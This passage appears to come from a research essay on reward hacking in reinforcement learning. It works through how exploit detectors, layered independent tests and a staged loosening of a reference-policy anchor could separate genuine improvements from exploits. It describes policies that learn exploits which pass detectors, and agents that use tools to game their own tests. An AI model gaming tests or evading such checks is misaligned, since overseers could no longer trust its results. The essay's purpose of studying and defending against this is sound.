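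Beigi and colleagues did not measure the most important error rate for this question, which is how often the Auditor would reject a legitimate new idea. They took their genuine answers from the preferred answers in an existing dataset, so the false alarms they measured involve familiar good behaviour.

Their training method gives some reason for concern. To choose examples of exploits, they gave each of the Hacker's answers a suspicion score:

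(1 − C) · G

G measures how far the reward of the answer being scored exceeds that of the preferred answer in the data. C measures how similar the answer's difference from the rejected answer is, in direction, to the preferred answer's difference from it. With G at 2, an answer with a C of 0.9 has a suspicion score of 0.2, and one with a C of 0.2 has a score of 1.6. This rule could label a real breakthrough an exploit, because a breakthrough might earn a higher reward than anything in the data and be good in an unfamiliar way.

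The researchers partly addressed this by choosing genuine answers with a low C and exploits with a high one. The Auditor's ranking accuracy fell only from 82% to 79%, so it had not just learned to reject anything in an unusual direction. But the genuine answers were not new discoveries. A better experiment would mix discoveries that people have since confirmed, such as AlphaEvolve's constructions, with exploits that scored equally well, and test whether detectors that had never encountered either could tell them apart.

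### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 new, high-scoring results, of which 100 are improvements and 900 are exploits. A test that passes 95% of improvements and 5% of exploits would pass 95 improvements and 45 exploits, so a result that passes has a 68% chance of being an improvement.

The value of a second test with the same error rates depends on whether it makes the same mistakes:

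| Tests | Improvements that pass | Exploits that pass | Chance that a passing result is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One test | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| A second test with independent errors | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| A second test that catches half of the remaining exploits | 90 | 23 | 80% |
| A second test with the same blind spot | 95 | 45 | 68% |

Two language models trained on similar text may both accept the same persuasive mistake, so checking with the second may add little. A judge's opinion and a timing test on different hardware are more likely to fail for different reasons. Designers can estimate how often two checks fail together by running both on a set of known exploits and counting how many pass both.

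The 95% figure is also likely to be too high if the test was trained on familiar work. If the test passes only half of the new improvements, it passes 50 improvements and 45 exploits. Only 53% of the passing results are then real improvements, and the policy has lost half of its discoveries. Adding more tests of this kind would raise that percentage but lose even more discoveries.

The calculation also assumes that the policy hasn't been trained against the test. If training taught the policy to produce exploits that pass half the time, 450 exploits would pass alongside the 95 improvements, and only 17% of passing results would be improvements.

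### Loosening the anchor in stages

These tests suggest a way to use an anchor without letting it permanently rule out improvements. Designers would first let a copy of the policy explore with little or no anchor, in an environment isolated from real users and systems. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that agents often have flexible tools, such as code execution or internet access, which make it harder to protect a test from gaming. The environment should therefore also block the copy's access to the tests and their code.

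The designers would then apply several different tests to the unusual high-scoring results. If the tests conflict on a result, they could send it to a person, much as the pessimistic imitator asks for help. They would add the results that pass to the reference data and retrain the reference policy on that data. They would weaken the anchor for the policy that people use only after this retraining.

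The order matters, as the three replies in the first section illustrate. The ordinary reply had a proxy reward of 1, the improved reply 2 and the exploit 3. Suppose that the new data raises the improved reply's reference probability from 0.1% to 10% and leaves the exploit's at 0.01%. The optimal policy would then give these probabilities:

| β | Improved reply, old reference | Exploit, old reference | Improved reply, new reference | Exploit, new reference |
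|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 7.1% | 74% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 66% | 83% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 4.3% | 96% |

With the new reference, a moderate penalty makes the improved reply common, which no value of β did with the old one, and keeps the exploit rare. If the penalty is too weak, the policy still mostly produces the exploit, because the reward model has not changed.

An exploit that passes the tests causes more damage here than in ordinary screening. Suppose the tests can't distinguish this exploit from the improved reply, and the new 10% of the reference contains both in the proportions from the odds example. If the tests are 68% reliable, the exploit ends up with about 90% of the policy's probability at β = 0.3. Even if they are 98% reliable, it ends up with about a third, because its higher reward multiplies its small share. The designers should therefore also use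 the exploits they catch to correct the reward. Cutting this exploit's reward to 1.5 would reduce its probability to less than 1% with 98% reliable tests.

AI companies could also limit how far their systems may exceed human ability and raise that limit in stages, only after showing adequate safeguards. One possible measure of ability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

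Such limits would control a system's general ability, whereas the procedure above controls particular kinds of behaviour. A model below a perplexity limit could still exploit a faulty test, and one well above it could produce a proof that anyone can check. A training process could use both, by limiting how capable the exploring copy may be and requiring separate evidence for each new behaviour it contributes.

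Researchers have tried most of the stages separately. AlphaEvolve and Sakana's system both generated candidates freely, tested them and reused the best, although they built on earlier programs instead of retraining a policy. AlphaGo Zero came closest to the full cycle, because each new network had to pass a test before it generated more training data, but every stage could be scored exactly in Go.

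For language models, NVIDIA's reference resets moved the anchor repeatedly, but the researchers did not first screen the new behaviour for exploits.

Deng and colleagues tried a more selective anchor. They trained briefly on trustworthy examples, identified the main directions in which the model's parameters changed, and restricted later reinforcement learning to those directions. After two passes through the data with the loophole, their models still scored 0.51–0.53 on the clean test, while models trained the ordinary way scored zero. Allowing more directions gave the model more freedom to learn but weakened the protection. They say that updating the trusted directions in rounds has given positive results, but they report no figures. They also planted the loophole themselves, so their study does not show whether such a cycle could recognise a valuable behaviour that nobody had anticipated.
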